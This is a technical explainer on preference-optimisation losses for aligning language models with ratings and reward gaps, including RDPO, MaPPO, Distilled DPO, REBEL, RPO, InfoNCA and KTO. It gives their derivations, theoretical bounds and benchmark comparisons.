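A variant called RIPO does set a target. It builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared error to train every implicit gap toward the same constant. RIPO adds the rating term to that constant:

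$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\hat\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta = \beta_1$, the targets for the two example pairs are 1 and 5.5.

If the ratings match the hidden reward, RDPO has a weaker KL penalty than DPO at the same $\beta$. The policy maximises $(1 + \beta/\beta_1)\,r$ with a KL coefficient of $\beta$, which is equivalent to maximising $r$ alone with a coefficient of $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$. When $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ are both 0.1, this coefficient is 0.05, half of DPO's. Some of RDPO's advantage could come from the weaker penalty, so DPO at $\beta = 0.05$ would be a fairer baseline.

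### Treating ratings as noisy measurements

RDPO treats the rating as a second reward. Viano and colleagues also propose a maximum-likelihood version, ML-RDPO, which treats the rating gap as a second measurement of the same reward. It assumes that the observed gap equals the true gap plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $V$, and that the errors in the rating and the preference label are independent for a given pair of responses.

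Under these assumptions, the likelihood of seeing both the label and the rating is the product of two probabilities. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and replacing the true reward gap with the policy's implicit gap gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta) + \frac{(g - \hat\Delta_\theta)^2}{2V}\Big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The second trains the implicit gap toward the observed gap, more strongly when $V$ is small. The second term alone is the loss of Distilled DPO, an earlier method.

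Splitting the loss makes missing ratings easy to handle. A pair without a rating contributes only the first term, and a pair with a rating but no preference label contributes only the second. The two kinds of data can come from different prompts. RDPO can't use the two separately because its rating gap is inside the sigmoid with the implicit gap. Setting a missing gap to zero would treat the pair as a tie, so Viano and colleagues first fit a reward model to the available ratings and use it to predict the missing ones.

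The balance between the two terms depends heavily on $V$. The negative gradient with respect to the implicit gap is $\sigma(-\hat\Delta_\theta)$ for the preference term and $(g - \hat\Delta_\theta)/V$ for the rating term. Viano and colleagues set $V$ to 0.01 in their main experiments. For a pair with a reward gap of 0.5, the preference term then contributes 0.5 at the start of training and the rating term contributes 50. With this $V$, the loss is almost a pure regression on the ratings, and the preference labels have little effect on any pair that has a rating.

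### What the theory guarantees

Preference labels carry little information about large reward gaps. In the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.97% of the time at a gap of 8, so it takes hundreds of labels to tell the two gaps apart, whereas a single accurate rating shows the difference. The known guarantees for offline methods that use only preferences therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

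Viano and colleagues proved that ratings can remove this factor. Their theorems bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one on the KL-regularised objective. For RDPO, the bound depends on whichever is smaller, the average squared error in the rating gaps or the error from estimating the gaps using preferences alone. RDPO's guarantee is therefore better than DPO's when the ratings are accurate, and matches it up to a constant factor when they aren't. The error from preferences shrinks as the dataset grows, but the rating error doesn't, so ratings should help most when pairs are scarce. This fits the ODPO experiments.

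The second guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It compares upper bounds, so it doesn't rule out RDPO doing worse than DPO in a particular training run. It also requires setting

$$\beta_1 = \beta \times \frac{\text{error of the rating gaps}}{\text{error from preferences alone}}$$

If the rating error were a quarter of the preference error, the right $\beta_1$ at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 0.025. But measuring the rating error requires knowing the true rewards, and the formula for the preference error contains an unspecified constant. The theorem shows that a safe value of $\beta_1$ exists, but not how to calculate it. The bound also applies to the objective with the weaker KL coefficient, so changing $\beta_1$ changes the objective as well as the guarantee.

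For ML-RDPO, the bound contains the smaller of $e^{R}R^2$ and $R^2 + V$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R = 5$ and $V = 1$, these are about 3,700 and 26, though the comparison ignores constants. The improvement depends on rating errors averaging out to zero. An AI judge that favours long responses makes systematic errors, which this analysis doesn't cover.

### Accurate, corrupted and missing ratings

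Viano and colleagues tested their methods on a version of UltraFeedback in which GPT-4 provided both the preferences and the ratings, so the data violates ML-RDPO's independence assumption. The main experiment therefore tests whether the size of the gap helps when the ratings and the labels already agree on which response is better.

The experiments covered three fine-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, and measured win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The baselines were DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only preferences; Distilled DPO, which uses only ratings; and RPO and MaPPO, which use both. RDPO did best for all three models on Arena-Hard and came second or third for each on AlpacaEval, where ML-RDPO did best for Mistral and Zephyr, and RPO did best for Llama. The best method for each model on each benchmark therefore used both preferences and ratings.

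The results depend on tuning. Viano and colleagues tried five values of $\beta_1$ and five of $V$ on Zephyr, chose the values that gave the highest AlpacaEval win rate, and used them for the other two models. Zephyr's win rate before preference training was 15.1%. Most of the standard errors are between 1 and 1.5 points.

| RDPO | Win rate (%) | ML-RDPO | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1 = 1$ | 11.7 | $V = 1$ | 2.4 |
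| $\beta_1 = 1/10$ | 23.4 | $V = 1/10$ | 17.7 |
| $\beta_1 = 1/40$ | 17.8 | $V = 1/50$ | 19.1 |
| $\beta_1 = 1/100$ | 16.0 | $V = 1/100$ | 23.5 |
| $\beta_1 = 1/125$ | 15.2 | $V = 1/200$ | 19.6 |

A poor choice of $\beta_1$ can remove the whole benefit. At $\beta_1 = 1$ the margin is a tenth of the reward gap, so RDPO is close to DPO, and training with it made Zephyr worse. This suggests that the shared training settings, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, may have been poor choices for DPO on this model. If so, a better-tuned DPO would narrow RDPO's lead.

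The best setting doesn't carry over between model sizes either. For the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the best $\beta_1$ was 0.005, a twentieth of the value for the larger models. With separate tuning, RDPO clearly beat the other methods on this model, but RPO and RIPO did better on the 135-million-parameter version.

To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of the Llama training pairs, without changing the preference labels. Performance barely changed at $\beta_1 = 1/10$, but at $\beta_1 = 1/40$ it fell quickly as the share of swaps rose. This is partly because a swapped rating turns the margin negative, which shrinks the weight on the pair but never reverses the direction of training. With a true gap of 1, the starting weight on a swapped pair is $0.27\beta$ at $\beta_1 = 1/10$ and only $0.02\beta$ at $\beta_1 = 1/40$.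 Giving the ratings more influence therefore discards more of the correct preference labels. Increasing random noise in the ratings also hurt performance less at the larger $\beta_1$.

ML-RDPO still beat DPO on Mistral with the ratings removed from half of the training pairs. This matters because developers can often afford to rate only part of a dataset.

### Scaling the rejected response's term

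All of these methods subtract a margin. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, instead multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by the reward gap, after rescaling the gap to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - g\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

With a gap of 1, this is the DPO loss. With a gap of 0, the rejected response drops out and training only raises the probability of the chosen one. The gradient for one pair is

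$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - g\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

where $u$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid in the loss. A margin changes the weight on the whole pair, while MaPPO also changes the balance between its two responses.

MaPPO targets pairs of responses with nearly equal rewards. In one example, a reward model gives scores of 0.95 and 0.91 to two responses that correctly calculate how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. DPO pushes the second down as hard as it pushes the first up, while MaPPO multiplies the downward push by the 0.04 gap between their scores. DPO training lowered the log-probability of the chosen response from −14.3 to −121.5, whereas MaPPO training raised it to −10.4. MaPPO still lowered the log-probability of the rejected response from −43.4 to −321.1, even though that response is also correct.

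Lan and colleagues found the same pattern on held-out pairs. When the reward gap was at most 0.1, the chosen response lost probability in 78.2% of pairs under DPO and 23.0% under MaPPO. When the gap was above 0.5, the figures were 6.5% and 4.5%.

MaPPO is short for maximum a posteriori preference optimisation, and Lan and colleagues present the scaling as the result of adding prior knowledge about rewards to DPO's likelihood. The derivation has a gap. The hidden reward equals the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, and this extra term cancels in DPO because both responses have the same coefficient. MaPPO multiplies the rejected response's reward by $g$, which leaves $(1-g)\,\beta\log Z(x)$. The loss omits this remainder, which is largest for near-ties, where the method differs most from DPO. MaPPO is therefore better understood as a plausible heuristic, and the case for it rests on the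 experiments.

The MaPPO experiments cover seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the model wrote eight responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the training pair. MaPPO beat DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for every model. On Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 32.0% to 38.2%, and the Arena-Hard score from 45.5% to 59.2%. DPO also lowered the same model's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 81.7% to 71.3%, while MaPPO lowered it only to 80.1%.

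Direct comparisons between the two trained models show smaller gains. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the MaPPO version of Qwen2.5 7B beat the DPO version 52.9% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Results for three other sizes were similar. Human raters favoured MaPPO more strongly, preferring its response on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts.

The choice of reward model affects the size of the improvement. In an iterative version of the experiment, where Qwen2.5 7B generated new responses between rounds of training, MaPPO added 14.7 points on Arena-Hard with the main reward model but between 3.7 and 4.9 points with three others. Lan and colleagues describe the method as having no extra settings to tune, but it requires gaps between 0 and 1. They pass the reward model's scores through a logistic function to get them, which compresses differences among very high or very low scores, so the choice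 of function affects which pairs count as near-ties.

In experiments by Viano and colleagues, RDPO and ML-RDPO both had higher win rates than MaPPO when averaged over the three larger models. But Viano and colleagues developed RDPO and ML-RDPO, and they used different training pairs and judges from the MaPPO team, so it remains unclear whether a margin or a scaled rejection term makes better use of the same reward gap.

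## Matching the policy's reward gap to a reward model's

A margin changes how strongly each pair affects training, but the loss still falls whenever the implicit reward gap widens. Other methods train the implicit gap to equal the gap between the two responses' scores. If a reward model scores two responses 8.0 and 7.5, training widens the implicit gap if it is below 0.5 and narrows it if it is above.

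### Why DPO has no stopping point

DPO can widen reward gaps without limit, even though the KL-regularised objective it comes from has a finite solution whenever the rewards are finite. This happens because most datasets have only one label per pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits a single label is infinite, because only an infinite gap gives that label a probability of 1.

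*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for DPO. If no two pairs share a response and the policy can set each response's probability separately, the DPO loss approaches its minimum only as the implicit gap on every pair goes to infinity. This is true for any positive $\beta$, which affects only how fast training approaches that limit. At the minimum, the rejected responses have zero probability, but the chosen ones only need a probability above zero. The policy may therefore put nearly all its probability on text that isn't in the data. Real models share parameters across responses and developers stop training early, so the proof describes a tendency rather than the usual outcome.

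A separate reward model outputs finite scores and has to fit many pairs at once, which limits the problem. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives losing this regularisation as one of two motivations for IPO.

IPO's constant target is finite but can't be right for every pair. Suppose a dataset contains the preferences A over B and B over C. With IPO's target of ½ for each pair, A ends up 1 above C. If the dataset also contains A over C, that pair has a target of ½ too, and no policy can meet all three targets. The best compromise puts A only ⅔ above C, so extra evidence that A is better than C shrinks the gap between them. Fisch and colleagues proved that the same happens in longer chains. Targets computed from scores avoid the conflict, because the gap between A and C is always the sum of the other two gaps.

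### Squared error

Distilled DPO, the method that Fisch and colleagues propose, penalises the squared difference between the two gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta_\theta - g)^2\big]$$

Here $g$ is the difference between a reward model's scores for any two responses to a prompt. The loss needs no preference labels, and developers can compute all the scores once, before training. Cardinal DPO uses the same loss with prices in place of scores.

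If the data covers every prompt and every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss is $\pi^*$, the solution of the KL-regularised objective. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. But real datasets have only a few responses per prompt, and the loss fixes only the relative probabilities of those responses, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, arrived at the same loss from reinforcement learning. They wanted a simpler replacement for PPO, which needs a second network to estimate expected rewards and a rule that clips large updates. They start from DPO's equation for the reward, with the current policy as the reference model. No trained model will satisfy this equation for every response, so they minimise the squared difference between its two sides, taking responses in pairs to cancel the partition function. In each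 round, REBEL samples two responses per prompt, scores them, minimises this squared difference and uses the new policy as the next reference model.

With exact training, each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them, an update known as mirror descent. After $T$ rounds, the probabilities have changed as much as they would in one round with $\beta/T$. Each round has a finite target, but the gap relative to the original model grows with the number of rounds.

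Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with an iterative version of DPO that also trains on fresh responses but uses only the sign of the reward gap. GPT-4 preferred a 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 55.1% of the time when the model was trained with REBEL, and 47.2% when it was trained with iterative DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%. The REBEL models moved slightly further from the reference model in both cases, which may account for part of the difference.

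In a second experiment, with Llama 3 8B, DPO and the first round of REBEL used the same responses, so this round is effectively Distilled DPO. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO, but their Arena-Hard scores were almost equal, at 34.5% for REBEL and 34.0% for DPO. Two more rounds lowered REBEL's Arena-Hard score to 30.0%, which Gao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

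### Using several reward models

A policy that matches a reward model's gaps also copies its mistakes. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose training against a set of plausible reward models. They look for the policy with the largest improvement over the reference model according to whichever reward model is least favourable to it. In practice, they minimise

$$\min_i\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta_\theta - g_i)^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

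where $g_i$ is the gap according to reward model $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The minimum may look like the opposite of caution, since the policy only has to match one of the reward models. The caution comes from the KL term, which favours the matching policy that is closest to the reference model.

To test this, Fisch and colleagues introduced a length bias into data for summarising Reddit posts. They used one reward model in place of human annotators to label the pairs and score the final summaries. It labelled the longer summary as better in 61% of the full dataset. The researchers selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, and trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

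When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the five-model version generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best. That reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, so its advantage didn't come from new information. The five-model result is harder to generalise, because the researchers designed the set around a bias they had introduced themselves. Using a set of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no improvement.

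Without a planted bias, the differences were small. On a dataset of helpfulness preferences, the five-model version beat the SFT model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In a direct comparison, distilled DPO with one reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

### Soft labels

The other way to set a finite target is to change the label. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, or MMPO, use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the score gap into a probability, $p = \sigma(\eta g)$, where $\eta$ scales the scores. They then train the policy to predict that probability:

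$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[p\log\sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\hat\Delta_\theta)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss when $p = 1$. In the paper's example, a poem rated 10 has a label of 0.95 against a poem rated 1, and 0.7 against a poem rated 7.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) had introduced reward-aware preference optimisation, or RPO, a few months earlier. Its loss is the KL divergence between the label and the policy's prediction:

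$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[p\log\frac{p}{\sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta)} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{\sigma(-\hat\Delta_\theta)}\right]$$

Expanding the logarithms gives the MMPO loss plus $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This extra term depends only on the scores, so it has no effect on the gradient. For the same $\eta$, the gradient of both losses on one pair is

$$-\,\beta\,\big(\sigma(\eta g) - \sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta)\big)\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}$$

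MMPO and RPO are therefore the same training method. If two implementations scale the scores or the loss differently, adjusting $\eta$ or the learning rate makes them equivalent.

The weight in this gradient is zero when the implicit gap equals $\eta g$. At other gaps, soft labels and squared error give quite different weights. The table gives the weight on a pair in units of $\beta$, with $\eta = 1$ and the squared-error loss halved. A positive weight widens the implicit gap and a negative one narrows it.

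| Reward gap | Implicit gap so far | DPO | Soft label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12 | −0.26 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00005 | −0.007 | −5 |

At the start of training, the soft labels weight the two pairs as a large panel's votes would, so one soft label can replace many votes if the scores are right. But soft labels do little to restrain large gaps. When the target is 5 and the implicit gap has reached 10, the pull back toward the target is only 0.007. Squared error enforces the target strictly, but it lets one badly wrong score have a large influence on training.

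Kim and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback for three epochs (passes through the data). In the third epoch, DPO's implicit reward gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's gaps stayed moderate and its score rose. The final scores were close, at 7.53 for MMPO and 7.40 for DPO. The difference was larger on data scored by Reddit votes, where DPO lowered the model's score from 6.84 to 6.49 and MMPO raised it to 7.23.

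Conservative DPO, which uses the same softened label for every pair, lowered the UltraFeedback score to 7.12, so the benefit there seems to come from fitting the label to each pair. On the Reddit data, however, ordinary DPO reached 7.08 when Kim and colleagues dropped the pairs with small vote differences. Most of MMPO's advantage on noisy data may therefore come from giving near-ties less influence.

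### A common framework

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, extended NVIDIA's method into a framework that covers many others. The general loss is a distance between the implicit gap and the scaled reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{D}[\hat\Delta_\theta \,\|\, \eta g]\big]$$

They consider two distances:

$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{sq}}[a\,\|\,b] = \tfrac12(a-b)^2, \qquad \mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}}[a\,\|\,b] = \mathrm{KL}[p_b\,\|\,p_a]$$

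Here $p_a$ is the distribution of a yes/no outcome that is "yes" with probability $\sigma(a)$. The second distance, which Sun and colleagues call the backward KL, is the RPO loss. The reward model's distribution comes first inside the KL, although the policy's gap comes first inside $\mathbb{D}$. If the reward model's distribution came second, the distance would grow without bound as the target gap grew, and the framework would not include DPO. Other papers use the names differently. Fisch and colleagues, for example, call a KL "forward" when the fixed distribution comes first, so it is safer to check the formula than the name.

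Different choices of distance and target give the following methods. Sun and colleagues derive most of them, and REBEL and MMPO fit the same pattern.

| Method | Distance | Target for the implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Backward KL | Infinity |
| Conservative DPO | Backward KL | The same finite constant for every pair |
| MMPO and RPO | Backward KL | $\eta g$ |
| IPO | Squared | ½ for every pair |
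| Distilled DPO | Squared | $g$ |
| REBEL | Squared | $g$, with a new reference model each round |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out | Squared, for several fresh responses | $g$, for each response against the average of the others |

The effect of the reward scale $\eta$ depends on the distance used. With squared error, doubling $\eta$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$, apart from the overall size of the loss. With backward KL, $\eta$ also controls how soft the labels are. At $\eta = 100$, a reward gap of only 0.1 gives a label of 0.99995, which makes the method almost identical to DPO. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 in their offline experiments, where backward KL did better than squared error.

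The last row of the table connects these losses to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE is a basic algorithm that samples responses and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In the leave-one-out version, the baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Take $K$ fresh responses and let $u_k = \eta\,r(x,y_k) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_k)$, which is the scaled reward minus the KL penalty for response $k$. Measuring every reward relative to the average of the others removes the partition function, and the gradient of the squared distance is

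$$-\,\frac{\beta K}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(u_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}u_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

At $\eta = 1$, this is the leave-one-out REINFORCE update, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning and regression on reward gaps then differ only in whether the responses come from the current policy or from a fixed dataset.

### Comparing more than two responses

Backward KL also extends to $K$ responses. A softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Applying it to the scaled scores and to the implicit rewards gives two distributions over the same responses:

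$$p_k = \frac{e^{\eta r_k}}{\sum_j e^{\eta r_j}}, \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The partition function would add the same amount to every implicit reward, which leaves the softmax unchanged. With two responses, the loss is ordinary RPO. Its gradient is $-\beta\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$, so training raises a response's probability when its label $p_k$ is higher than the policy's prediction $q_k$.

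*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) had already derived an equivalent loss, InfoNCA, from a classification problem. Suppose someone draws one response from the best policy $\pi^*$ and the other $K-1$ from the reference model, then shuffles them. The task is to identify the response from $\pi^*$. The probability that it is response $k$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_k\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)$, and therefore to the exponential of that response's scaled reward. The correct probabilities are thus the softmax of the scaled rewards, and InfoNCA trains the policy's implicit rewards to reproduce them. Its loss, $-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$, differs from the KL only by a term that doesn't depend on the policy. The derivation assumes that the dataset's responses come from the reference model, but various other models wrote the responses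 in UltraFeedback.

For a worked case, suppose three responses to one prompt have scores of 8.0, 7.5 and 3.0. At the start of training, all the implicit rewards are zero, so the policy's prediction is ⅓ for each. The push on each response is its label minus ⅓:

| Score | Label, $\eta = 1$ | Push, $\eta = 1$ | Label, $\eta = 5$ | Push, $\eta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0.620 | +0.287 | 0.924 | +0.591 |
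| 7.5 | 0.376 | +0.043 | 0.076 | −0.257 |
| 3.0 | 0.004 | −0.329 | 0.000 | −0.333 |

If DPO paired the best response with each of the others, it would push the probabilities of the second and third down equally hard. The softmax loss at $\eta = 1$ slightly raises the probability of the second response, because it is much better than the third. At $\eta = 5$, the loss pushes the second response's probability down too. The reward scale therefore determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of a good response that isn't quite the best.

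At $\eta = 1$, the loss reaches its minimum when the first response's implicit reward is 0.5 above the second's and 5 above the third's. Implicit rewards of 0, −0.5 and −5 satisfy this, but so do −2, −2.5 and −7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the second solution lowers the log-probability of the best response by 20.

Chen and colleagues observed such declines with both DPO and InfoNCA, and proposed a variant, NCA, that gives each response its own target:

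$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[p_k\log\sigma(\hat r_k) + \frac1K\log\sigma(-\hat r_k)\Big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a target of $\log(K p_k)$. For the three responses at $\eta = 1$, the targets are 0.62, 0.12 and −4.38. The gaps between them are the same as before, but the best response now has to gain probability.

On UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, InfoNCA raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's MT-Bench score to 7.63, compared with 7.34 for DPO on one pair per prompt. DPO on all six possible pairs scored 7.38, so the extra responses alone don't explain the improvement. However, DPO trained on the best response paired with each of the other three beat ordinary DPO in 58.1% of direct comparisons, slightly more than InfoNCA's 56.9%. Chen and colleagues also found that InfoNCA's MT-Bench score rose as they increased the number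 of responses from two to four, but Sun and colleagues found no significant benefit from the same change.

### How NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B

The largest early use of these losses was in Nemotron-4 340B, an open model that NVIDIA released in 2024. NVIDIA had trained it with DPO and found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses kept falling, even when the chosen responses were good. Long training led to overfitting, and scores often rose on one benchmark while falling on another.

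The developers already had the information to set better targets. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings had ranked the responses in most of their preference pairs, and its scores showed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones while others were far worse. DPO treated both kinds alike, and the developers thought this made the model unlearn good responses unnecessarily.

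NVIDIA used RPO after DPO instead of replacing it:

1. Two stages of SFT, first on code and then on a general mixture, prepared the model for preference training.
2. One pass of DPO used 160,000 pairs with high-quality chosen responses. A small SFT loss on those responses helped to keep their probabilities up.
3. The first round of RPO started from the DPO model and also used it as the reference model. It had 300,000 pairs, a looser quality filter, $\eta = 1$ and an even smaller SFT loss.
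4. Two more rounds followed, each with the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference.

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school-level maths) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
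| IFEval (exact instructions) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The first round brought most of the improvement, including 16.5 points on IFEval, and no benchmark ended below its DPO score. But the report includes no comparison with DPO continued on the same 300,000 pairs with the same resets of the reference model. The new data, the extra training and the resets could each account for part of the gain, so the results show that the whole recipe worked at this scale, but not how much the reward gaps contributed.

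## Learning from single scored responses

The preference methods described so far all need at least two responses to the same prompt. But much of the feedback available to developers concerns a single response, as when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's answer, or a program tests one solution to a coding problem. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out that such feedback is much more abundant than preference pairs, because ordinary users can produce it, while companies usually pay people to compare responses. Methods that learn from single scored responses are called pointwise.

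### The term that no longer cancels

The obvious approach is to train the policy's implicit reward to equal the score. But the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

so the right target is the score minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, the term that cancels only when two responses share a prompt.

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ acts as a threshold. The best policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does if the response's reward is above the threshold, and less if it is below. The threshold lies between the average and the highest reward of the reference model's responses to the prompt, and it moves toward the highest as $\beta$ shrinks.

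Suppose the reference model's responses usually score about 8 on an easy prompt and about 3 on a hard one. A response that scores 6 is poor for the easy prompt and very good for the hard one. Training on the raw scores would treat a 6 the same way on both prompts. It would also push up the probability of every response with a positive score. If all the scores are positive, the probabilities can't all rise, because they have to add up to one.

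### What a pair hides

Pairwise losses avoid the threshold, so they don't account for whether a response is above or below it. As Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre note in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), they can lower the probability of the weaker of two good responses and raise the probability of the better of two bad ones.

A pairwise loss also doesn't determine the total probability of the two responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a reference model that can give only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The single training pair marks B as better than A, and C never appears in the data. Suppose training makes B twice as likely as A. A and B could then have probabilities of 0.23 and 0.47, which leaves C at 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.2, which raises C to 0.7. The DPO loss is the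 same in both cases, even though the second policy mostly gives a response that nobody has judged.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this problem likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Im and colleagues still train on pairs but add a penalty for changing the two responses' total probability, after adjusting for length. A pointwise method instead gives each response its own target, but it must deal with the threshold to do so.

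### KTO and its reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the threshold with an idea from psychology. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the authors of prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Its reference point is the policy's average implicit reward on the prompt:

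$$z(x) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - z(x))\big] & \text{if the response is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(z(x) - \hat r_\theta(x,y))\big] & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

Training moves the implicit rewards of good responses above the reference point and those of bad responses below it. The coefficients $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad responses count, respectively, which helps when one kind greatly outnumbers the other.

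In principle, this reference point removes the partition function. At the best policy, each response's implicit reward is its true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the average implicit reward contains the same term. Subtracting the average from a response's implicit reward cancels that term and leaves the response's true reward minus the policy's average true reward.

Computing $z(x)$ would require sampling from the policy for every prompt, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt and averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs. It uses this average, or zero if the average is negative, as the reference point for the whole batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. A shared reference point also can't correct for differences between prompts, which is why Richemond and colleagues describe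 KTO as assuming a constant partition function.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it weights difficult examples. Let $u$ be the difference between a response's implicit reward and the reference point. With $\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$, the gradient weight is $\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is $0.25\beta$ at $u = 0$, $0.10\beta$ at $u = \pm 2$ and $0.007\beta$ at $u = \pm 5$. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives almost no weight to such examples. This protects the policy from wrong labels but can stop it from learning from hard examples with correct labels.

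To compare the two methods on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good response and one bad one. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The difference was especially large for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, which solved 53.5% of school-level maths problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% when they kept only one response per prompt, which halved the data. With Llama 7B, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good responses and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate.

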